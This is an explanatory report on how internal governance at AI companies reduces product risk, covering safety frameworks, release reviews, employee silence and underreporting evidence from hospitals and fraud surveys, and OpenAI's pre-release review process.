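# How well internal governance structures reduce the risks of a company's AI products

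## What internal governance consists of and how its effect can be measured

Internal governance is the set of roles, rules and checks a company uses to try to keep harmful AI products from reaching people. It includes reviews before release, executives named as responsible for risk, internal auditors, board committees, channels for employees to raise concerns, and monitoring of products in use. Most of these structures are older than the AI industry. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk officers, audit departments and board risk committees for decades.

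AI companies have also begun publishing safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks from their models and what they will do about them. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that responsible-AI policies are spreading among organisations in general, but more slowly than the use of AI.

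A company can have all of this and still ship a harmful product. Much depends on what happens when the people closest to the product don't care about a problem, or care but keep quiet. Employee silence means withholding a concern, often out of fear or a sense that speaking is useless. An indifferent employee has no concern to withhold, so an anonymous hotline, which may help a frightened engineer speak up, will have no effect.

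### One product from training to use

A company might train a language model and plan to sell it as an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks on the user's computer. The assistant's product risk is the probability of each harm it could cause multiplied by that harm's severity, added up over all the harms. A frequent small harm (bad advice about a tax form) and a very unlikely enormous one (real help with a biological weapon) therefore both count. Residual risk is the product risk that remains after all checks and safeguards are applied.

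The checks begin during training. Engineers test unfinished versions of the model against capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company has said it will need stronger protections. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, sets a "High" threshold in biology at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company may not release a model that reaches the threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A standing role, meaning a permanent post with named responsibility for risk, can also be involved at this stage. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant decisions to train or deploy a model, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

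A company's staff probably use its AI assistant well before the public does, so a check at public release comes too late to prevent problems during that internal use. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI developers by outside experts, only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing relates to internal use. It said that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

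The next step is the release review, where the company must decide whether the model or feature may be released, based on test results and other evidence. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into one report and the planned protections into another. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. The framework also allows leadership to decide without the group. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees leadership and can demand information and reverse its decisions.

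Once the assistant is on sale, the company monitors it through automated filters, samples of usage, complaints and incident reports. A reporting channel lets employees raise concerns outside the normal chain of command at any stage. In the version of its framework that Stelling and her colleagues read, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. The last part is internal audit, a team independent of senior management that checks afterwards whether risk controls worked and reports to the board. An auditor might pick ten releases from the past year and check whether the engineers ran the tests that the review relied on, and whether anyone met the conditions that the reviewers attached.

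### Detection, escalation, action

Any governance structure lowers risk only if three steps all happen: someone or something finds the problem (detection), the finding reaches a person with authority (escalation), and that person changes or stops the product (action). If *d* is the chance of detecting a given problem, *e* the chance that a detected problem is escalated, and *a* the chance that an escalated problem leads to effective action, the structure stops the problem with probability *d* × *e* × *a*. With 0.9 at every step, it stops about 73% of problems. If escalation drops to 0.3 because employees are reluctant to report bad news to their superiors, it stops about 24%. Better testing would then barely help, since even perfect detection would raise the figure only to 27%.

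The same arithmetic shows why a company should ask what triggers each check. A report-triggered check starts only when an employee raises a concern, while a mandatory check runs on every product or release. Two checks that each stop 73% of problems, and that fail independently, together let through about 7%. But if both checks depend on a report from the same engineer, neither starts when that engineer says nothing, so the second adds almost no protection.

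Mandatory checks don't need a volunteer to start them, but people still have to carry them out. An indifferent tester can run the required tests badly, choose easy ones, or file a worrying result under "known issues". A mandatory check therefore protects best when the rules specify what the test covers, someone else can reproduce the result, and the consequence follows without anyone having to volunteer to act.

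Financial firms usually divide responsibility for managing risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in 2013 and revised in 2020. The first line is the product teams, who build the product and manage its risks. The second is a risk function that advises the product teams, monitors them and challenges their judgements. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two. The first two lines are part of management, but internal audit answers to the board so that the board can get information without relying on the executives it oversees.

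Under this design, product teams know the assistant best but also have the strongest reason to ship it. Auditors are more independent because they have no launch date to meet, but they may not understand the AI model well enough to recognise a poor test. The risk function sits between them and often sees only what the product teams choose to show it. Critics also object that when three groups share responsibility for a risk, each can assume that another has dealt with it. Bank supervisors widely recommended the design after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but good studies of whether the design as a whole lowers risk are hard to find. Most existing research concerns internal audit.

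In AI companies, it can be unclear who makes risk decisions and who advises and challenges the people making them. Stelling and her colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's framework which of these roles the Responsible Scaling Officer has, and an officer with both would be reviewing their own work.

### Four ways to measure an effect

The easiest way to test whether a governance structure works is to compare firms that have it with firms that lack it, but careful firms tend to adopt more controls, which biases the comparison. A company whose founders worry about misuse will probably appoint a risk officer, and it will also train its models more cautiously, hire more testers and turn some customers away. In a simple comparison, the effects of all these measures would be attributed to the officer. Researchers can adjust for size or profit, but no database records how much the founders worry.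 The bias can also run the other way. When companies add controls after a scandal, or because their business is dangerous, the firms with the most controls look worst.

Comparing one company before and after it introduces a governance structure removes the differences between firms but creates other problems. AI models and the number of people using them change from month to month, so last year's product is a poor baseline for this year's. A more serious problem is that better detection raises incident counts. Suppose an assistant causes 200 harmful incidents a year and the company notices 10% of them, so it records 20. After the company sets up proper monitoring, harm falls to 120 incidents a year and the company notices 40% of them, so it records 48. Harm has fallen by two fifths, but the recorded count has more than doubled. A manager judged on that count would have good reason to switch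 the monitoring off. A company can also lower its count by making incidents harder to report.

Randomised introduction deals with both problems in principle. An organisation randomly chooses which teams get a new check, or gives it to every team in random order, and compares teams that have the check with teams that don't. Because the assignment is random, careful teams should be in both groups. Introducing the check to teams on different dates without randomising is weaker but still useful, because an outside event is unlikely to cause a change in each team just after that team gets the check.

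Disasters are too rare for a practical trial to detect even a large reduction in their risk. If each AI company had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster and a governance structure halved it, a trial would need roughly 4,700 company-years with the structure and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. With twelve companies split into two equal groups, that would take nearly 800 years. Trials therefore measure more frequent problems, such as errors, near misses, or defects found in a review. This is reasonable, but it assumes that whatever reduces frequent small failures also reduces rare large ones. For example, a checklist that catches mislabelled test data may not affect a company's decision to launch a product early because a competitor has launched one.

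The remaining method is to trace single cases. An investigator reconstructs who knew of a problem, when they knew, whom they told and what that person did. No other method shows the three steps separately. If a statistical comparison shows that a review had no effect, for example, tracing a case can show that the reviewers found the fault and an executive overruled them. Most of the direct evidence on AI companies comes from single cases.

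Publicly known cases, however, are not a representative sample. Failures come to light through lawsuits, leaks and journalism, but prevented harms are seldom published, because a company has little reason to disclose that a reviewer stopped a dangerous feature. This makes internal governance look worse than it is, while the successes that companies choose to publish make it look better. Even a well-documented success doesn't show what would have happened without the governance structure, since someone else might have caught the fault later. Cases are good evidence of how a structure can fail, but not of how often it fails.

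Banking, medicine, aviation and corporate compliance offer larger samples and longer records than the AI industry, and some of their results come from proper comparisons. These results are mostly useful for understanding mechanisms, such as whether a required check catches faults that volunteers miss. The size of an effect in a hospital is a poor guide to its size in a company that ships a new kind of product every few months.

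### What companies have promised on paper

Because outcomes are so hard to measure, most assessments of AI companies evaluate their documents instead. In the most detailed assessment, carried out at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each score runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and a firm commitment ("we will") earns more than a tentative one ("we may consider").

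Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere, which builds models for businesses, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, which the benchmark calls the "peer ceiling".

Risk governance has the widest gap. The median is 20%, the best real company (Anthropic) reaches 49%, and the peer ceiling is 75%. Stelling and her colleagues suggest that the difficulty is adoption, because boards, auditors and risk officers are familiar institutions and nearly every component of risk governance has been described by at least one AI company. Risk analysis has a ceiling of only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

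| Structure in the framework | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Two at 25%, two at 10%, seven at 0% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic at 25%, nine at 10% or below |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | Six companies, 75% | Four more at 50% or higher, two at 10% |

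The differences between criteria in the table are more informative than the totals. Companies write most fully about how they will decide whether to proceed, and least about who would independently check that decision. Even a good score can be ambiguous. Microsoft earned its 50% by placing its framework under the company's general internal audit, but it is unclear from the text whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only whether staff had followed procedure. All twelve companies score zero on a related criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

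Results also depend heavily on what an assessor counts. METR records whether a framework contains an element, and it found that all twelve have provisions on accountability and nine set out the timing of evaluations. SaferAI scored how much each company had committed to, and gave seven of the twelve 10% or less for how often they would test. That criterion bears directly on whether a check is mandatory, because a framework that mentions testing without setting a schedule leaves somebody to decide each time that a test is due. Anthropic received full marks for tying its tests both to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored nearly as high for committing to a test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

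Stelling and her colleagues stress that none of these figures measures conduct. A company may do more or less than it publishes, so its score may be too low or too high. Their example of a company doing less is xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company gets credit for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, and G42 came third overall and second on governance.

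Two companies revised their frameworks while the scoring was under way, and both revisions lost detail. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils with a part in safety decisions, but its new text referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Without those names, it is harder to trace whether a warning reached a person with authority.

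Anthropic's change was larger, and the company argued for it in public. SaferAI had scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required protections in place in time. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company now holds that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since otherwise it might fall behind. GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, also notes that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in under five months, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had sections on risk reports and on how outside reviewers are chosen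 and what access they get. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, whatever impression outsiders had formed. The same is true of every voluntary framework, which limits how far any score can be relied on.

The newest broad assessment is the summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts assessed nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. They also examined who could stop a release. At OpenAI, the leadership can override the Safety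 Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions.

Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the edition half a year later, Anthropic's grade for governance and accountability rose from B- to B and Meta's from D to D+, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. Google DeepMind's stayed at C-. Changes this small mean little, since the panel gained a member between the editions and reviewers choose their own weights. The grade also reflects almost nothing about auditors or risk officers, because three of the category's four indicators concern whistleblowing. In the safety frameworks category, Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- even though it gave up its pause commitment during the same months, a retreat that one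 reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Apparently a framework can become more detailed and less binding at the same time, and a single grade cannot show both changes.

The index relies mainly on public material and companies' voluntary survey answers (four of the nine returned no survey), and its compilers say they cannot verify individual company claims. Where reviewers could compare a policy with a company's record, the two were often inconsistent. They judged this to be true of the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Checking whether practice matches policy for the other structures would require access to test logs, minutes and release decisions, which few outsiders have had. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to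 hire external safety auditors.

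## Why employees do not raise problems and how much is missed

A check triggered by reports works only if an employee notices a problem, cares about it and tells someone with authority. Employees who could do this keep quiet for at least four reasons. The reasons affect different steps, so addressing one can leave the others in place.

Indifference hinders detection. An engineer who doesn't care whether an assistant gives bad medical advice won't look for it, and may not recognize it as a problem when it appears in a test log, so there is nothing to escalate. Fear of consequences doesn't affect detection but stops escalation, because the person who found the flaw worries about what will happen to them if they mention it. The belief that speaking up is useless also stops escalation, though it usually starts with a failure at the action step, where managers heard earlier warnings and did nothing.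 The assumption that someone else will speak up stops escalation only when several people know of the problem, and it probably grows stronger as more of them do.

### What employees say about their own silence

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important, and only about half felt comfortable speaking up in general. They most often kept quiet about the performance of a boss or colleague (37.5% of interviewees), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). One in five had kept quiet about an ethical or fairness issue. A man at a nonprofit said that he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about holes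 in the research process. If testers at an AI company did the same, a release review would rely on test results that the testers doubted.

Most interviewees gave more than one reason. Thirty per cent feared being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, 22.5% feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% didn't want to hurt or embarrass somebody else. The researchers explain why more people feared a bad label or a damaged relationship than punishment. Office workers with a bad label lose credibility, and their colleagues stop sharing information and helping them, which harms their work and then their career. This can happen without any manager retaliating, so a promise not to dismiss people who speak up addresses only part of what they fear.

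The interviews give less support to the idea that people stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues also knew about the issue and felt uncomfortable raising it. The researchers counted unsure answers as "no", so the true number may be higher. Many of them had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. This looks more like shared fear than like each person waiting for someone else to speak, but the result for the company is much the same, because ten employees who know of a flaw do not give it ten independent chances of hearing about it.

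The 85% figure comes from volunteers whom Milliken and her colleagues recruited from part-time MBA classes. They told the volunteers that the study was about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with a story to tell. The figure counts anyone who had *ever* kept quiet in their current organisation, and interviewees had been in their jobs for four years on average, so it doesn't show what share of concerns goes unspoken. Because the interviewers asked about issues that had troubled people, the study could not detect indifference.

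Some employees may become indifferent after being silenced. One man in information systems raised a concern about company policies and was ordered to shut up. He could not risk losing his job, and describes going "into a detached mode, making me a 'yes man'". Milliken and colleagues suggest that employees may become apathetic and withdrawn when silence confirms their sense of futility. If so, a company with many indifferent employees has not necessarily hired badly, because some of them may have cared until they were told to keep quiet.

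Fear doesn't always rest on experience, however. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, carried out four studies of beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Interviews in a large corporation suggested that such beliefs hold people back even from suggestions meant to help the company. A survey then examined whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. A blog summary of the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of them:

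- The boss identifies with the thing under criticism and will take the criticism personally.
- Nobody should speak without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up harms careers.

Employees rarely test these rules. Someone who never goes over the boss's head doesn't find out whether the boss would have minded, so a false belief can last a whole career. According to *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), employees absorb these rules over time from their dealings with authority, so a new, well-meaning manager inherits the habits that earlier managers created. The beliefs don't always feel like fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, an article for communications staff, quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".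 An employee who feels this way might truthfully say in a survey that they are not afraid of retaliation.

The rule about solid data is probably the most harmful of the five for AI products. Early evidence of a serious fault may be three strange outputs in a thousand test runs, with no explanation and no fix. An employee who waits for evidence good enough to present may not raise the problem until after the release.

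Interviews can't show what causes silence, because people may not know their own reasons or may prefer flattering ones. Morrison, See and Pan partly tested the cause with a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. They concluded that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. This is consistent with both fear and a sense of futility, because people without power are easier to punish and ignore.

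### How much hospital staff leave unreported

None of this research measures how many problems a company fails to hear about. Measuring that requires someone to find the problems independently and then count how many of them employees had reported. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), contains such a count. The office has no stake in making any hospital look good.

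HHS OIG randomly sampled 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Screening of billing data, medical records and readmissions picked out 420 cases. Physicians then read the records and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Of these, 128 were serious and 174 caused temporary harm that needed treatment. HHS OIG asked the 195 hospitals involved whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event, and 189 hospitals answered, covering 293 events.

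All 189 hospitals had an incident reporting system, but the systems had captured only 40 of the events, or 14%. Severity made little difference, as staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

The hospitals' administrators also explained why they thought each report was missing. For 62% of all events, they believed that staff had not thought the event needed reporting. Perhaps nobody had made an obvious error, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened so often that it had become normal. Staff reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, a common cause of harm, but they reported every patient fall, which safety campaigns often target. For another 25% of events, the administrators said that staff usually reported that kind of harm but hadn't this time.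 They suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

The fourth reason for silence, the assumption that someone else will speak, is therefore real but secondary. If staff had reported every event of the kinds they normally report, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%. The other 62% would still have gone unreported because nobody thought there was anything to report. A nurse who treats an infection plainly cares about the patient, but if the nurse doesn't report it, the reporting system misses it just as it would if the nurse were indifferent. An AI company could have the same problem with any fault that its engineers have come to regard as normal for models.

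These explanations came from administrators rather than the staff who had kept quiet. Administrators may not know that staff are afraid, and those who do know have little reason to tell a federal inspector. Fear may therefore explain some of the 62% that administrators attributed to misunderstanding. HHS OIG also warns that the 14% may be too low, because hospitals may have lost reports in the two years between the events and its request, or withheld them over worries about liability. Even so, the true figure is unlikely to be above 50%, because hospitals would have to have lost or withheld most of their reports.

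Of the 40 reported events, the hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after 5. Those 5 are fewer than 2% of the harm events in the study, but not all of the others should have led to a change, because some of the harm was unavoidable and some problems need no new policy.

A 2025 follow-up found a higher capture rate, but it counted everything in the hospitals' surveillance systems as well as staff reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 harm events among patients who left hospital in October 2018, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. HHS OIG could not tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%, so the rise from 14% to 35% is not evidence that staff had become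 more willing to report. If anything, it suggests that hospitals can find many harm events without relying on staff to volunteer them.

Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the misses to hospitals' narrow definitions of harm. A narrow definition limits mandatory checks as well as voluntary reporting, because in both cases people look only for what the definition covers.

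Two companion studies help to distinguish failing to notice harm from failing to report it. In the 2008 data, hospitals reported only about 1% of harm events to the states, although around 12% met a state's reporting requirements. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* explains that the hospitals' internal systems had not identified most of the events they should have reported but didn't. In the later data, hospitals had captured 94 events and had to report 15 of them to regulators, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported only 5. Poor detection can therefore hide weak escalation until detection improves.

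### Why the fraud figures look so different

People who favour reporting channels often cite fraud statistics, which seem to contradict the hospital results. The best-known come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate fraud by employees against their employers. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, tips exposed 43% of frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit 2%. Tips have come first in every edition since 1996.

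The two results measure different things. HHS OIG started with harm that had occurred and measured how much of it staff had reported. ACFE started with frauds that had already been discovered and asked how each was first detected. In its online survey, each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE counted a case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. The 2,402 usable cases therefore exclude any fraud that nobody noticed.

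Suppose employees commit 1,000 frauds and investigators discover 200, 86 of them through tips. Tips would have exposed 43% of the discovered frauds but only 8.6% of all frauds. Tips can therefore be a company's best way to detect fraud and still miss most of it. The real number of undiscovered frauds is unknown, so nobody can calculate from ACFE's 43% what share of all frauds tips expose.

Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips therefore started roughly 24% of the investigations, slightly less than internal audit and management review together (28%). The typical fraud exposed by a tip had run for 12 months, compared with 6 months for frauds exposed by surveillance or monitoring. Part of that difference may reflect the kinds of fraud that monitoring is good at finding.

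The choice of starting point still doesn't explain everything. ACFE looked at how discovered cases came to light, and in the later hospital data such cases were found through record review and monitoring. Fraud and medical harm leave different traces. Fraudsters usually hide what they do (only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no concealment), so a colleague may notice a fraud that an auditor reading forged documents would miss. Fraud also has a culprit and breaks a rule that everybody knows. Medical harm often involves no culprit or broken rule, but it does leave a chart that an independent physician can read.

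AI products can have both kinds of problem. An assistant that regularly gives slightly wrong dosages resembles the hospital case. Staff may see the errors as normal, but a reviewer with the logs and a clear definition of harm could find them without an employee reporting them. A manager who drops an unfavourable test from the evidence for a release resembles the fraud case, because the records look complete and only an insider knows what is missing. A company that replaced reporting with mandatory checks would be unlikely to discover the dropped test.

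### Evidence from software engineers and AI insiders

There is much less research on silence inside AI companies. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of a related group, people who work on software. It surveyed 115 of them and interviewed 21 of those respondents about ethical concerns they had had at work, which ranged from military uses and privacy to advertising and surveillance. Some worked on machine learning, but most of the concerns were about ordinary software. The researchers recruited through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, and say their results can't show how common any concern is. People without concerns had no reason to take part, so this study too misses people who are indifferent.

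The engineers describe companies responding very differently to small and large concerns. One interviewee reported a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, and the company investigated eagerly, because recent accidents had put everyone on edge and nobody wanted the fault. The same person later objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. He proposed a fix, but the client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. The largest concern was that of an engineer at a payday lender who thought the whole business was wrong and saw no point in raising it, since "you're actually asking to shut down the business". Internal channels may therefore work quite well for bugs but carry almost nothing about whether a product should exist, and a count of successful reports would not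 show what is missing.

Engineers who feared raising problems mentioned dependants, medical conditions and the need for a good reference. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on US work visas who lose their jobs may have to leave the country if they can't quickly find another. Savings, parents who could help and, in one case, a life insurance payment made it easier to object. Culture had less predictable effects. Trust and access to executives helped some people to speak up, but others found it harder to confront a friendly boss. One said that remote work had made speaking up easier because he cared less what his manager thought.

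Engineers who gave up on raising concerns often responded in other ways, some of which could raise product risk. A few deliberately did poor work or pretended to finish a task. One wrote a bad system for getting past spam filters. That may have been good for the public, but doing the same to a safety-relevant component would leave a hidden, unreported defect. Others moved to a different project or resigned. One contractor who turned down the work saw the company hire someone else and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. When people who object leave and are replaced by people who don't, a team can become more indifferent without anyone changing their mind.

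The man who had objected to the insurance feature said he afterwards went into new jobs trying not to get too involved, so that he could leave easily if somebody asked him to do something unethical. This resembles the detachment in Milliken and colleagues' interviews.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a larger survey, of 421 developers, by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that surveils citizens. The question was hypothetical and didn't reveal why they would build it. Some may approve of such tools, some may not care, and some may object but expect to be penalized for refusing. The high rate of regret suggests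 that the last group is not small. A company that relies on employees to object can't tell the three groups apart before the feature ships.

The main source on AI companies themselves is the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. Its *Call on AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former employees of frontier AI companies. AIWI reports that many of them don't know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system, and suspect that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One insider felt badly informed about the procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

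These answers closely match the older research. The interviewees expect punishment that is social and hard to prove, and their discomfort about even asking how the system works is what Detert and Edmondson would predict from beliefs that nobody tests. However, the interviews are weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them, and it published the quotations as part of a campaign for more openness. Employees who contact a whistleblowing charity are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

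Better data may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers their concerns, barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate what people report. In June 2026 AIWI was still collecting answers and had promised a report. Until the results are published, there are no figures for how many AI employees have a concern, how many of those have raised it, or what happened next. Because employees choose whether to take part, even the finished survey will provide little information about those who don't care.

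### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much these differences matter. *The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in an AI company.* Ten people know of a flaw in an assistant, and each reports it with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that at least one report arrives is

*R* = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

One employee who felt personally responsible and reported with probability 0.40 would be as useful as all ten. A check finds the flaw with probability *d* = 0.6, and management acts effectively on what it learns with probability *a* = 0.5.

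Suppose first that the check is report-triggered. Someone must report, the check must confirm the flaw, and management must act, so the company prevents the harm with probability

*R* × *d* × *a* ≈ 0.12.

If all ten people stay silent, the check never starts and the probability is zero.

Now suppose that the company runs the check on every release and keeps its reporting channel as well. Management fails to hear of the flaw only if nobody reports it and the check also misses it, which happens with probability (1 − *R*)(1 − *d*) ≈ 0.24. The company then prevents the harm with probability

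[1 − (1 − *R*)(1 − *d*)] × *a* ≈ 0.38.

If all ten stay silent, the mandatory check still works alone and prevents the harm with probability *d* × *a* = 0.30.

Making the check mandatory accounts for only part of the improvement from 0.12 to 0.38. The rest comes from letting a report persuade management by itself, whereas in the report-triggered version a report has no effect unless the check confirms it. If management took reports seriously without any check, reports would prevent the harm with probability *R* × *a* ≈ 0.20. The mandatory check adds 0.18 to that. A company that requires confirmation before it takes an employee's report seriously therefore loses a good part of the benefit of what its employees know.

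The calculation also assumes that the ten people decide independently, but the interviews on silence make this doubtful. If they share a boss and have all seen the same colleague get into trouble, they may all speak or all keep quiet. In the extreme case they behave like one person, and *R* falls to 0.05. The report-triggered check then prevents the harm with probability 0.015, while the mandatory check with reporting still prevents it with probability 0.31.

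The flaws that employees report can also overlap with those that checks find. The engineers who write the tests may have the same idea of what counts as harm as the engineers who might report it, as with the hospitals' narrow definitions. If the check would find every flaw that people would report, and *R* and *d* keep their values, reports add nothing to the mandatory check and the combined figure drops from 0.38 to 0.30. The report-triggered check improves from 0.12 to 0.20 because it confirms every report. With complete overlap, both designs miss the same 40% of flaws. Extra reporters or a second run of the same test won't find these flaws, but someone with a different idea of harm might.

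| Assumption | Harm prevented by a report-triggered check | Harm prevented by a mandatory check beside reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people decide independently | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| All ten stay silent | 0 | 0.30 |
| All ten speak or stay silent together | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| The check would find everything that people report | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Management acts on 5% of findings, not 50% | 0.012 | 0.038 |

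The mandatory check is better in every row, but if testers are indifferent and *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.2 as a result, the check's figure for a silent workforce falls from 0.30 to 0.10.

The last row, where *a* is 0.05, is the worst. Even perfect detection and reporting would prevent only 5% of such harms. A low *a* would probably also reduce *R*. A quarter of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had kept quiet because they thought speaking up would make no difference, and in a company that ignores 19 findings out of 20 they would be right. Each ignored warning gives the people who saw it a reason not to report the next problem, and management may take their silence as a sign that its products are getting safer.

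## Safety review before release

A release review can force a decision where managers tend to ignore warnings. Engineers have to run the tests even if they never report problems otherwise, and executives have to fix or accept flaws they would rather not hear about. How much this helps depends on which products go to review, what the reviewers see and whether they can stop a launch.

### How OpenAI's review works

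OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a pre-release safety review in detail. The review covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three AI capabilities that could cause such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

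At OpenAI, a launch needs review if it could plausibly reach one of the capability thresholds and no earlier review covers the risk. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, and AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only staff will use them. It also includes major changes to how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. An incremental update needs review only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but someone first has to notice that a case is unclear and tell the group.

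Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI has already set a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the group in a Capabilities Report, together with any observations that affect how to read them. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The group doesn't decide on the scores alone, because it also considers how sound the tests were.

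If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that the protections work and the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the protections, or find them inadequate and propose conditions, such as stronger safeguards or release only to trusted customers. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

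OpenAI can also lower its standard for protections, but only if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise and remain more protective than the competitor.

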